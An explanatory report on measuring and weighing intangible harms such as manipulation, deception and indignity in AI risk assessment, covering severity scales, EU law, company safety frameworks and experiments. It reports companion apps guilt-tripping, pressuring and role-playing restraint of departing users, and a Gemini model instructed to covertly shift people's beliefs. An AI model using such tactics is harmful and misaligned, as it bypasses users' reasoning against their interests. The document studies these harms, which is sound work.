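# Quantifying intangible harms such as manipulation and indignity in AI risk assessment

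## What intangible harms are and what weighing them requires

Intangible harms are injuries with no material or financial form, such as distress, humiliation or loss of privacy. Risk assessors estimate how often a system will cause harm and how severe that harm will be, so that a developer or regulator can decide what to fix first and what to forbid. Severity can be measured in familiar units when the harm is a broken arm or an empty bank account. But AI systems can also deceive, manipulate or demean people without causing material or financial damage, and assessors must then decide how much weight to give these harms relative to material and financial ones.

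Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot, a program that people talk to for friendship or romance, with one million users. Each user tries to end a conversation ten times a month, for a total of ten million attempts. The bot answers one attempt in ten with guilt ("You're leaving already?") or with false urgency, a hint that something important cannot wait. Users therefore receive one million manipulative replies a month, but nobody loses any money.

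*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found manipulative replies to 37.4% of farewells sent to five popular companion apps, so one in ten is a conservative assumption. Ten goodbyes a month is a less conservative one. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in the paper's three datasets contained an explicit farewell, so a user who says goodbye ten times a month probably has between one and three conversations a day. If either assumption is off, the monthly count changes in proportion.

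### Tangible and intangible harm

The usual distinction between tangible and intangible harm comes from *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Tangible harm is material, so an outsider can observe it, verify it and determine definitively whether it occurred. Intangible harm generally cannot be observed directly, although outsiders may see the event that caused it and its consequences. The example in the paper is a child who comes across a violent video. A bystander can see the video and the child's tears, but the harm is separate from both and could occur even if the child never cried and nobody else was there.

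One incident can cause both tangible and intangible harm. The Dutch Tax Authority used a risk model to wrongly accuse thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. The debts that followed were a tangible harm. The model also treated a second nationality as a high-risk factor, and that unequal treatment was an intangible harm.

CSET keeps the categories apart because people identify some harms more reliably than others. When its staff spent a year annotating about 100 AI incidents, they identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that a disappointment for viewers, while others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. "Reasonable people often disagree about what constitutes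 intangible harm," Hoffmann and Frase write. This disagreement makes records of intangible harms less consistent, though it doesn't make the harms themselves smaller. The records were inconsistent enough that when CSET applied its scheme to a public database of AI incidents, it stopped separating intangible harms that had occurred from those that might occur.

### Deception, manipulation and indignity

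*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons, while manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias. Deception, which the paper treats as a special case of manipulation, means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. Coercion differs from all of these because it takes away choices, typically through a threat too serious to defy.

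The chatbot's replies fall into different categories. "I exist solely for you", a line from the companion-app study, is deception if the user comes to believe it. "You're leaving already?" makes almost no claim and works by making the user feel guilty. Some of the real apps role-played grabbing the user by the arm. This isn't coercion as long as the user can still close the app, although El-Sayed and colleagues also use the word for forceful and threatening language.

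Philosophers disagree about whether a guilt trip is manipulation, and the definition chosen changes how many of the million replies count as manipulative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that guilt trips are hard to miss, so a strict reading of the hidden-influence definition excludes a large part of the replies. Two rival accounts include them. One treats manipulation as trickery, which includes tricking someone into feeling more guilt than the occasion deserves, and the other treats it as pressure that stops short of coercion.

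Manipulation is also hard to define for language models because they may have no intentions. Some philosophers conclude that software manipulates only in a looser sense. Others, following Michael Klenk, look for indifference to whether the influence gives the target real reasons. A system can display this indifference without having a plan. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the issue by defining manipulative outputs by their likely effect on a person's decision-making. This is the workable choice for an assessor who has transcripts but no access to anyone's motives.

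Indignity is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* distinguishes four broad meanings of the word: composure, integrity, social rank, and the worth that all humans share equally. Law and ethics mostly use the last two. In those senses, a dignitary harm is an injury to a person's standing as someone owed respect, whether or not it causes distress or loss.

In *Dignity and Defamation*, Waldron (2010) uses this idea of standing to distinguish indignity from offence. A published claim that all Muslims are terrorists attacks Muslims' standing as members of society, whereas an attack on the Koran may hurt them deeply without affecting that standing. Waldron admits that the distinction is delicate, because people also feel hurt, anger and shame when their dignity is attacked. Distress is therefore decent evidence of a dignitary harm, but it does not define one well.

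Not every wrong demeans its victim. *What's So Special About Human Dignity?* (Etinson, 2020) gives the example of a thief who takes Sheila's bicycle from a rack. The thief has wronged Sheila, but few people would call the theft a violation of human dignity. It looks like an assault on dignity if Sheila is disabled, the bicycle was custom-built at great cost as her only independent transport, and the thief planned the theft to take that away. Etinson concludes that dignity concerns social status, and that violating it means humiliating or degrading someone. By that test, most of the chatbot's guilt trips are manipulative without being demeaning, while a reply that mocked a user for having no other friends would be both. An assessor therefore needs to count manipulation and indignity separately.

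### Process harm, outcome harm and harmless wrongs

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm, and most of the weighing depends on this distinction. Process harm is the harm in being manipulated or demeaned, whatever the result. Outcome harm occurs when the influence succeeds and the person ends up worse off. On their account, manipulation always involves process harm and may or may not lead to outcome harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, a parent who follows sound advice to cook a nutritious meal may not know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

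In the chatbot case, each of the million replies is a process harm by definition. The number of outcome harms is unknown but almost certainly smaller. A user who stays up talking and sleeps through an exam is worse off, but a user who stays for two minutes and enjoys them is not, and neither is one who closes the app at once.

Laws and evaluations differ over whether to consider process harm, outcome harm or both. The EU's AI Act tests for outcomes, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, argue that a developer testing a model before release needs to measure both, because at that stage the model's behaviour is what the developer can reliably observe. They use the frequency of manipulative cues as a stand-in for process harm, and changes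 in people's beliefs or behaviour as a stand-in for outcome harm. The second stand-in is imprecise because, by their own definition, a changed belief is an outcome harm only if it works against the person's interests, and researchers cannot ethically do real damage to volunteers to test this.

Philosophers disagree about whether process harm counts as harm. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, discusses a case devised by the philosopher Arthur Ripstein. While you are out, a stranger lets himself into your home without damaging the lock, naps in your bed in clean pyjamas and a hairnet, and leaves everything spotless. You are no worse off, yet the stranger has plainly wronged you. The case challenges the injury hypothesis, the view that an act wrongs someone because it goes against some interest of theirs.

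One reply is that the nap did set back an interest, your interest in controlling what happens in your home. Healey has some sympathy for this but doubts that we must find such an interest each time to be confident that someone was wronged. David Owens proposes instead that people have an interest in its being wrong to use their property without consent. Healey objects that this assumes what it should explain. He would drop the hypothesis and use interests to justify a general rule against using other people's beds uninvited. On his view, whoever breaks that rule wrongs you, even when doing so sets back none of your interests.

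The choice between these answers determines what a severity weight measures. If manipulation sets back an interest in control, then the user loses something with every guilt-laden reply, and the weight measures the size of that loss. If manipulation breaks a rule that protects users in general, the weight measures how serious the violation is. In that case, a scale that measures only how well people's lives are going would give a score of zero for everyone who shrugged the reply off.

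Most philosophers would object to that zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes someone who uses a manipulative tactic to keep a friend from going back to an abusive partner. The friend benefits, and the act may be right on balance, but it still seems that an honest way of helping would have been better. Few if any writers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. But Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not typically bad, because small manipulations make ordinary social life easier, and Sophie Gibert argues that it is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. If Cohen is correct, a bot's feigned sadness in saying "so soon?" may be no worse than a dinner host's, and some of the million replies should be given no weight.

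### The formula and its third term

Risk assessors commonly combine frequency and seriousness by multiplying them:

expected harm = people exposed × rate of the event × severity weight

The severity weight sets how much one instance of a harm counts relative to another. The chatbot gives one million people an average of one manipulative reply each per month, so the expected monthly harm is 1,000,000 × 1 × *w*, where *w* is the weight of a single reply.

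The first two terms come from counting. The company knows how many users it has, and reviewers can read a sample of replies. Reviewers can be consistent. In the companion-app study, two coders using a list of six tactics reached almost perfect agreement, but they were two of the study's authors and had drawn up the list themselves, so outsiders might agree less. The count still depends on a definition, as the dispute over guilt trips showed, but applying the definition is routine work once an assessor has fixed it.

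An average can also hide how the events are distributed among users. If each goodbye carries an independent one-in-ten chance of a manipulative reply, about 349,000 users receive none in a given month, 387,000 receive one, and 264,000 receive two or more. The formula gives a lonely person's second guilt trip the same weight as someone else's first. The two may not be equally harmful, and the count provides no way to tell.

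More usage data would show how users reacted, how long they stayed and what they did next, but someone would still have to decide how much being manipulated matters. Hoffmann and Frase left the severity of harms to future work and said that research on how to measure it, particularly for intangible harms, was continuing.

To multiply the number of incidents by a severity score, an assessor needs scores that show how many times worse one harm is than another. Suppose the chatbot also produces 2,000 replies a month that mock a user's disability. Guilt trips outnumber these replies 500 to one, so they do more total harm only if one mocking reply is less than 500 times as bad as one guilt trip.

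An ordinal scale gives only rank order, like finishing places in a race, so when scores are added up, the order of the totals can depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If there are 1,000,000 guilt trips and 2,000 mocking replies in a month, scoring a guilt trip 1 and a mocking reply 2 gives totals of 1,000,000 and 4,000, which makes guilt trips the greater harm. Scores of 1 and 1,000 give the same ranking, but the totals become 1,000,000 and 2,000,000, which makes mockery the greater harm.

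On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Moving the zero by ten points turns the scores of 1 and 1,000 into 11 and 1,010. The gap between them is unchanged, but the totals become 11,000,000 and 2,020,000, so guilt trips again have the higher total.

A ratio scale has a true zero, as kilograms do, so four kilograms is twice two. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change the order of the totals. Only this kind of scale supports the formula. To use it, an assessor must define what counts as no harm and be able to defend a claim such as "one of these is 500 times as bad as one of those".

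## How AI risk assessments score intangible harms

Common severity scales for AI harms are ordinal. A person or language model picks a level from a short list, such as negligible, minor, moderate or severe, and an assessor may then treat the level as a number. Laws and company policies add thresholds, so a harm below a threshold may never receive a score.

### Incident scores, product forms and rights assessments

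The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* holds severity scores for incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems. The initiative's overview page, *How is AI harming us?*, puts the number of incidents at 1,600. Each incident has a separate score, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), for every type of harm on the tracker's list.

A language model does the scoring. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original procedure. The model first summarises the reports on an incident and makes a structured list of the harms in them. It then rates the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong scores. Mylius based the ten original types of harm on the CSET framework. Five cover bodily injury, money, property, infrastructure and the environment,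 and the other five cover malicious content, privacy, differential treatment, civil rights and democratic norms.

None of these ten types obviously covers a chatbot guilt-tripping a user. The tracker now has 13 types. Two of the additions, psychological harm and epistemic harm, are a closer fit, but indignity still has no type of its own.

In spot checks, Mylius found that about 20% of incidents may have a severity rating one or two points away from the one a human would give. Differences were more common when the score depended on the wording of the reports than when it depended on a count, so scores for intangible harms are probably less reliable. The initiative now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the supporting article has not yet been published.

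Even perfectly reliable scores would not fit the formula for expected harm. The "negligible" level includes both incidents with a little harm of a given type and incidents with none reported. The levels also do not match across types of harm, since Mylius does not claim that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical harm. An older scale in the AI Incident Database did make such comparisons. Its "moderate" level covered both incidents that injured people without killing them and incidents that materially affected civil liberties, which equates a broken arm with a loss of liberty.

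Companies can also score harms before they release a product. Microsoft describes its harms modelling as an "informal framework for product teams". A team considers the severity, scale (how many people it could reach), probability and frequency of each type of harm. Microsoft's summary form then shows one overall rating of low, moderate or high for each type. It lists emotional or psychological distress, dignity loss and manipulation alongside physical damage and economic loss. In the sample form, distress, privacy loss and manipulation are rated high, dignity loss moderate and economic loss low.

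Intangible harms can therefore outrank a financial one on this form. But the ratings are words, and a note on the form describes them as the result of a qualitative assessment that helps the team decide what to mitigate first. Two teams could agree on all four factors and still disagree on the overall rating. The guilt trips would probably rate low on severity and high on the other three factors. Whether they count as a moderate or a high harm depends on how much the team thinks those three factors offset the low severity.

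Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use certain credit-scoring or insurance systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk AI system. They must describe how they will use the system, how often and for how long, which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific risks of harm those groups face. They must also explain who will oversee the system and what they will do if the risks materialise. The article contains no scale for grading the severity of harm to a right.

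Human-rights practice offers one way to score intangible harms. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, severity depends on how grave an effect is, how many people it reaches, and whether the victims can be restored to their former position. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero has proposed a more detailed model for AI. Assessors grade the gravity of the effect on a right and the effort needed to reverse it, then look up the severity in a table that combines the two. They derive likelihood in the same way, from probability and exposure. They score each right separately, so a low grade for privacy cannot offset a high grade for non-discrimination.

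This kind of table avoids multiplying labels, but its author still has to decide what goes in each cell. Dignity fits awkwardly because Article 1 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights declares human dignity inviolable, so grading a violation as "low" sounds odd.

The Act's rules on reporting serious incidents have a similar gap. They cover breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, but *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers cannot yet apply this test. Someone would first have to list the relevant obligations, decide what breaches each one, and work out what a breach would look like in the data a developer holds.

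### Where multiplying levels fails

Many risk assessments multiply a severity level by a likelihood level and rank harms by the product. Suppose harm A has severity 4 and likelihood 2, while harm B has severity 2 and likelihood 5. A scores 8 and B scores 10, so B ranks higher.

The five severity levels could also be labelled 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, because an ordinal scale fixes only their order. Harm A, on the fourth level, would then score 8 × 2 = 16, while Harm B, on the second level, would still score 2 × 5 = 10. A would now rank first, although neither harm has changed.

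Even if the likelihood numbers are sound, A outranks B only when the fourth severity level is more than two and a half times as bad as the second. The first set of labels makes it twice as bad and the second makes it four times as bad, but the scale itself doesn't establish how much worse it is.

If one harm is both more severe and more likely than another, it ranks higher whatever numbers are assigned to the levels, provided the numbers are positive and increase with each level. The ranking is arbitrary only when one harm is more severe and the other more likely. In a grid of five severity levels and five likelihood levels, this is true of 100 of the 300 possible pairs of cells. Manipulation by a chatbot will often be in such a pair, because it is frequent and usually mild, while the harms it is compared with are often rare and severe.

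### Methods for ranked severities

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, tried to rank harms using only the order of severity levels. They used 816 expert annotations from the AIAAIC repository, another public collection of AI incidents. Each annotation records a type of harm and the people it affected, such as users, workers or vulnerable groups. The method ranks these groups from least to most severely affected, then counts how often each type of harm affects each group.

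The resulting score, AIH, is the area under a curve. Suppose there are three groups, and a type of harm falls on the lowest-ranked group 50% of the time, on the middle group 30% and on the highest-ranked group 20%. The curve starts at (0, 0) and, for each group from lowest-ranked to highest, moves right by that group's share and up by one third. It therefore passes through (0.5, 1/3) and (0.8, 2/3) and ends at (1, 1), and the area under it is 0.4. If the shares were reversed, with half the harm falling on the highest-ranked group, the area would be 0.6. On the AIAAIC data, political and physical harms scored highest.

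In this version, severity depends only on which group the victim belongs to. A broken arm and a humiliating remark rank the same if both happen to a worker, so the score cannot show how indignity compares with injury.

AIH also has the relabelling problem. Every step up the curve has the same height, and the area equals the average rank minus one half, divided by the number of ranks. Ordering harms by AIH is therefore the same as ordering them by average rank. Vei and colleagues acknowledge that AIH is a linear transformation of the Criticality Index, a cyber risk measure that uses average ranks.

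A harm's average score depends on the spacing between severity levels. Suppose every incident of one harm is at level 3 out of 5, while 60% of the incidents of another are at level 1 and 40% are at level 5. If the levels are scored 1 to 5, the averages are 3 and 2.6, so the first harm looks worse. If they are scored 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the averages are 4 and 7, so the second looks worse. Vei and colleagues report that their rankings stayed stable when they reordered the groups or added noise to the annotations, but neither test changes the distance between levels.

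*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) applies AIH to the MIT data, which has severity scores for the harms themselves. The paper uses a June 2026 export with 1,498 incidents and the ten original types of harm. For each type, an incident has one score for direct harm, one for indirect harm and one for harm that the rater infers from the description. AIH handles one of these scores at a time, so the paper also introduces a method that combines all three.

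That method starts from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show inequality. They rank people from poorest to richest and plot the share of total income held by the poorest 10%, then the poorest 20%, and so on. The Gini index expresses how much the curve bends as a single number. When several quantities are measured at once, there is no single way to rank people. Lorenz zonoids avoid the need for a ranking because they use every possible subgroup's share of each total. Each subgroup's shares are plotted as a point, and the zonoid is the solid shape that encloses all the points. Versions of the Gini index exist for zonoids too.

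When the index is applied to AI harms, the five severity levels take the place of people, and the number of incidents at each level takes the place of income. A high index means that incidents are concentrated at a few levels. The result is the same whether those levels are mild or severe.

Environmental harm ranked first on both of the paper's main indices, yet the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that only one incident has a direct environmental score above 1. The relative distance-Gini index equals 0.462 when all the scores for a type of harm are at the same level, whether negligible or catastrophic. Environmental harm scored 0.461 and ranked first because nearly all of its scores are negligible.

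The other main index, the normalised volume-Gini, puts the ten types in exactly the opposite order to AIH for direct harm:

| Type of harm | AIH, direct harm | Volume-Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 (1st) | 0.499 (10th) |
| Civil rights | 0.316 (2nd) | 0.525 (9th) |
| Privacy | 0.311 (3rd) | 0.537 (8th) |
| Financial | 0.306 (4th) | 0.542 (7th) |
| Differential treatment | 0.305 (5th) | 0.554 (6th) |
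| Democracy | 0.274 (6th) | 0.600 (5th) |
| Physical | 0.273 (7th) | 0.626 (4th) |
| Property | 0.260 (8th) | 0.643 (3rd) |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 (9th) | 0.656 (2nd) |
| Environmental | 0.250 (10th) | 0.658 (1st) |

Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index does not by itself mean greater severity, and they advise reading it together with AIH and information about the incidents. They also suggest that the five highest categories may deserve closer examination when setting priorities. An assessor who followed only that suggestion would start with environmental and infrastructure damage and reach last civil rights and malicious content, which have the highest average direct severity in the same data. AIH is the better guide for setting priorities, despite its equal steps.

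Both methods also rely on counts of reported incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* points out that such counts mix how readily people report a harm, how widely the AI system is used, and how often it causes harm per use. People may be more likely to report losing money than being made to feel guilty by a chatbot.

### Harms that build up from small events

The MIT scale rates single incidents, so by the initiative's own account it misses diffuse harms that build up across many events. Gomez and colleagues tested how much this matters by designing an eight-step procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and running ten cases through it. One step required a severity of at least 4 out of 5.

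Two of the cases consisted of many small events. In one, users of the chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The other concerned psychological harm from chatbots, including OpenAI's disclosure that roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of serious mental distress. By the scale's written descriptions, neither case reached level 4 for any single type of harm. Both reached level 3 for several types, but the scale had no rule for combining them. The descriptions also fit none of the main harms, which were distress, emotional dependence and violated dignity.

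Both cases were escalated anyway, because another step let assessors group related events and judge the severity of the whole cluster. That seems to have depended more on the assessors' judgement than on the written levels. The test is also small, and Gomez and colleagues both designed and applied the procedure, so the results illustrate the gap but don't show how often it would affect real assessors' decisions.

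For continuing harms, they propose monitoring the rate instead of waiting for an incident. Banks already do this with fraud, expecting some losses and escalating when losses exceed a set tolerance. The company behind the companion chatbot could raise an alarm if the share of goodbyes the chatbot answered with a guilt trip rose from 10% to 15%. The company could detect that change without a severity weight, but would need one to decide whether the original 10% was acceptable.

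### Thresholds in EU law

Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulative AI systems only if they meet three conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

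The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's ban on manipulative AI cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. To judge whether a harm is significant, authorities should consider its severity, context, cumulative effects, scale, intensity, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people affected. The guidelines set no numbers and leave authorities to decide case by case. They do not list indignity as a separate harm, so a humiliated user would generally have to show psychological harm.

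The Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may suffer discomfort and stress as they quit, but the Commission does not consider significant harm likely, so the ban does not apply. The chatbot still bypasses its users' reasoning, which El-Sayed and colleagues would call process harm, but Article 5 does not count process harm on its own.

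Most of the companion bot's million replies would also fall outside the ban, because a user who stays two minutes longer has not suffered significant harm. But the Act's preamble recognises that harms can accumulate over time, so a bot that gradually cut a vulnerable user off from friends and family might meet the test even if no single reply did.

A separate instrument, the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), covers the general-purpose models on which such products run. It is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. For the most capable models, it specifies four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, which it defines as the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A model that guilt-trips one lonely person into staying online falls far short of that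 definition, though a model that did so to millions might come closer.

Signatories to the Code of Practice must set clear, measurable thresholds for how much of each systemic risk they will accept, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The companies choose those thresholds themselves. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

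### How AI companies treat manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 as a "critical capability level", a point at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the level and labels it exploratory. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm "at severe scale". The framework gives no figure for this level. It treats manipulation as misuse, so it focuses on people who use a model to manipulate others, whereas the companion bot manipulates its own users in the ordinary course of business.

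Google DeepMind also introduced lower "tracked" levels in version 3.1, for harm that is significant but not severe. It has set these levels for weapons of mass destruction and for models that might evade human control, but not for manipulation. It says it may add more, and that other parts of its responsibility programme deal with less severe risks.

Anthropic covers AI risks in two documents. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July, deals with catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic's account of its voluntary commitments, the policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. They do not cover manipulation, which Anthropic assesses under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that it published to meet a requirement of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

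OpenAI tracked persuasion as a separate risk until April 2025, when version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* dropped it. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even on OpenAI's list of topics for further research, and rejected defending only against threats that can be specified in advance. One critic told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the change to the same magazine, arguing that manipulation is hard to test for before release and less clearly defined than a risk such as help with a biological weapon.

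OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. Its definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident, figures close to those in SB 53. A million separate instances of guilt-tripping would not reach either figure, because they cause no financial loss and are not a single incident.

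OpenAI estimates severity and probability and describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It does neither for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can show how often a model manipulates people, but OpenAI would still need a severity weight to compare manipulation with the other three risks.

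## Measuring how often AI systems manipulate people and with what effect

Researchers can measure manipulation by counting manipulative replies, or by checking what people believe and do afterwards. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study that did both. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

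### Google DeepMind's experiments

Participants first gave an answer on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments, they said which of two supplements they preferred.

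The researchers then split participants at random into three groups. A control group read cards that leaned towards one side. The other two groups chatted for at least five exchanges with the model, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. For one of these groups, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative cues. For the other, they specified no cues and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

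Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and made two choices, one that cost nothing, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser, and one that involved money. American participants, for example, could give part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group or stake a $1 bonus on the investment strategy they had just chosen. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end.

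For participants who started out neutral or on the side that the model or cards favoured, a belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80. For those who started on the opposite side, a belief counted as flipped if it crossed the midpoint.

Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. In finance, 316 people who talked to the model instructed to manipulate strengthened their belief and 328 did not, which gives odds of 0.96. Among the people who read cards, 99 did and 489 did not, which gives odds of 0.20. The ratio of the unrounded odds is 4.76, but the share of people who strengthened their belief was only about three times as high (49% compared with 17%).

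A ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards. Brackets mark ratios whose 95% confidence interval includes 1, so chance could explain the difference.

| Outcome | Model's instructions | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Told to manipulate | 1.46 | 4.76 | (1.04) |
| Belief strengthened | Covert goal only | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | Told to manipulate | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
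| Belief flipped | Covert goal only | 1.83 | 3.05 | (0.79) |
| Petition or advice | Told to manipulate | 1.34 | (1.20) | (1.07) |
| Petition or advice | Covert goal only | 1.25 | (1.16) | (1.05) |
| Money | Told to manipulate | (1.25) | 1.52 | (1.16) |
| Money | Covert goal only | (1.25) | 1.38 | (1.02) |

The model changed beliefs more than the cards did in policy and finance, but its effect on behaviour was smaller. In health it made little difference, and with only a covert goal it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

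But these ratios also depend on how persuasive the cards were. Cards strengthened the beliefs of 17% of eligible participants in finance and 58% in health. The model told to manipulate strengthened the beliefs of 49% in finance and 59% in health, even though its odds ratio was far lower in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been unusually appealing because they took the form of reviews by people who had tried the supplements. They also suspect that built-in safeguards on health topics made the model less engaging, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health than in finance.

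### More cues without more influence

To measure process harm, the researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They used a second language model to check each reply in the policy experiments for these cues. At least one cue was found in 30.3% of replies when the first model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only a covert goal.

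The rate was more than three times as high in one group as in the other, but the outcomes were almost the same. Beliefs strengthened in 56% of eligible participants who talked to the model told to manipulate and 55% of those who talked to the model given only a covert goal. The figures for flipped beliefs were 49% and 46%, for petitions 40% and 39%, and for donations 15% in both groups. None of these differences was statistically significant.

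Instructions to manipulate made the model more effective on some measures in finance and health. In health, 55% of eligible participants flipped their belief when the model was told to manipulate, compared with 41% when it had only a covert goal. But the researchers had validated their judge only on policy conversations, so they have no cue counts for finance or health.

Participants were less likely to adopt the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on their surroundings. The researchers revised these correlations after finding a data-filtering error and did not adjust them for the number of comparisons. The direction of causation is also unclear, since a model may appeal to guilt or fear because the person is already resisting.

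Manipulation may still have an effect, but the experiments cannot separate it from the effect of discussing the subject with a one-sided chatbot, because no participants talked to a model without a covert goal. When given only a covert goal, the model flipped 46% of opposing beliefs on policy, compared with 31% for the cards, although more than 90% of its replies contained none of the eight cues. Something other than those cues, such as relevant facts or the back-and-forth of a conversation, probably did much of the persuading.

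Process harm and outcome harm therefore need separate measures. An assessor using only the cue rates would conclude that the instruction to manipulate made the model more than three times as harmful, while one using only the policy outcomes would conclude that it made almost no difference and would miss the extra attempts to bypass people's reasoning.

### Companion apps and the user's goodbye

Companion apps show a similar gap between frequency and effect. The 37.4% figure for manipulative replies to a goodbye comes from an audit by De Freitas and colleagues, who collected 200 replies from each app. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. A sixth app, the wellness companion Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so companion apps can avoid this behaviour. The 37.4% is the average of the other five apps' rates, not weighted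 by their number of users.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics in an experiment. They had 1,161 participants after excluding a few people who failed a comprehension question. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or a manipulative line taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

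| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hint that the user will miss something | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Pressure to respond | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Suggestion that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
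| Claim that leaving will hurt the companion | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

The two most common tactics had the smallest effects. If the experimental results carried over to the apps, 1,000 goodbyes would lead to about 128 complaints that the user was leaving too soon, which would add some 3,500 seconds of conversation. The same goodbyes would lead to only about 58 hints that the user would miss something, but these would add about 4,700 seconds. The complaints would therefore rank as the bigger problem if replies were counted, but not if added time were measured.

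The same results suggest that if all one million of the companion chatbot's monthly manipulative replies were "You're leaving already?", users would spend roughly 7,500 extra hours a month in the app. We can't tell from the extra time alone whether users would be worse off.

Participants' questionnaire answers suggest that curiosity and anger each explained part of the extra engagement, while enjoyment and guilt did not. The researchers had expected guilt to matter little, because a single short chat creates little closeness. They also read 250 conversations in which the participant had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of these, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many kept chatting out of politeness, including some whom the companion had pretended to grab by the arm.

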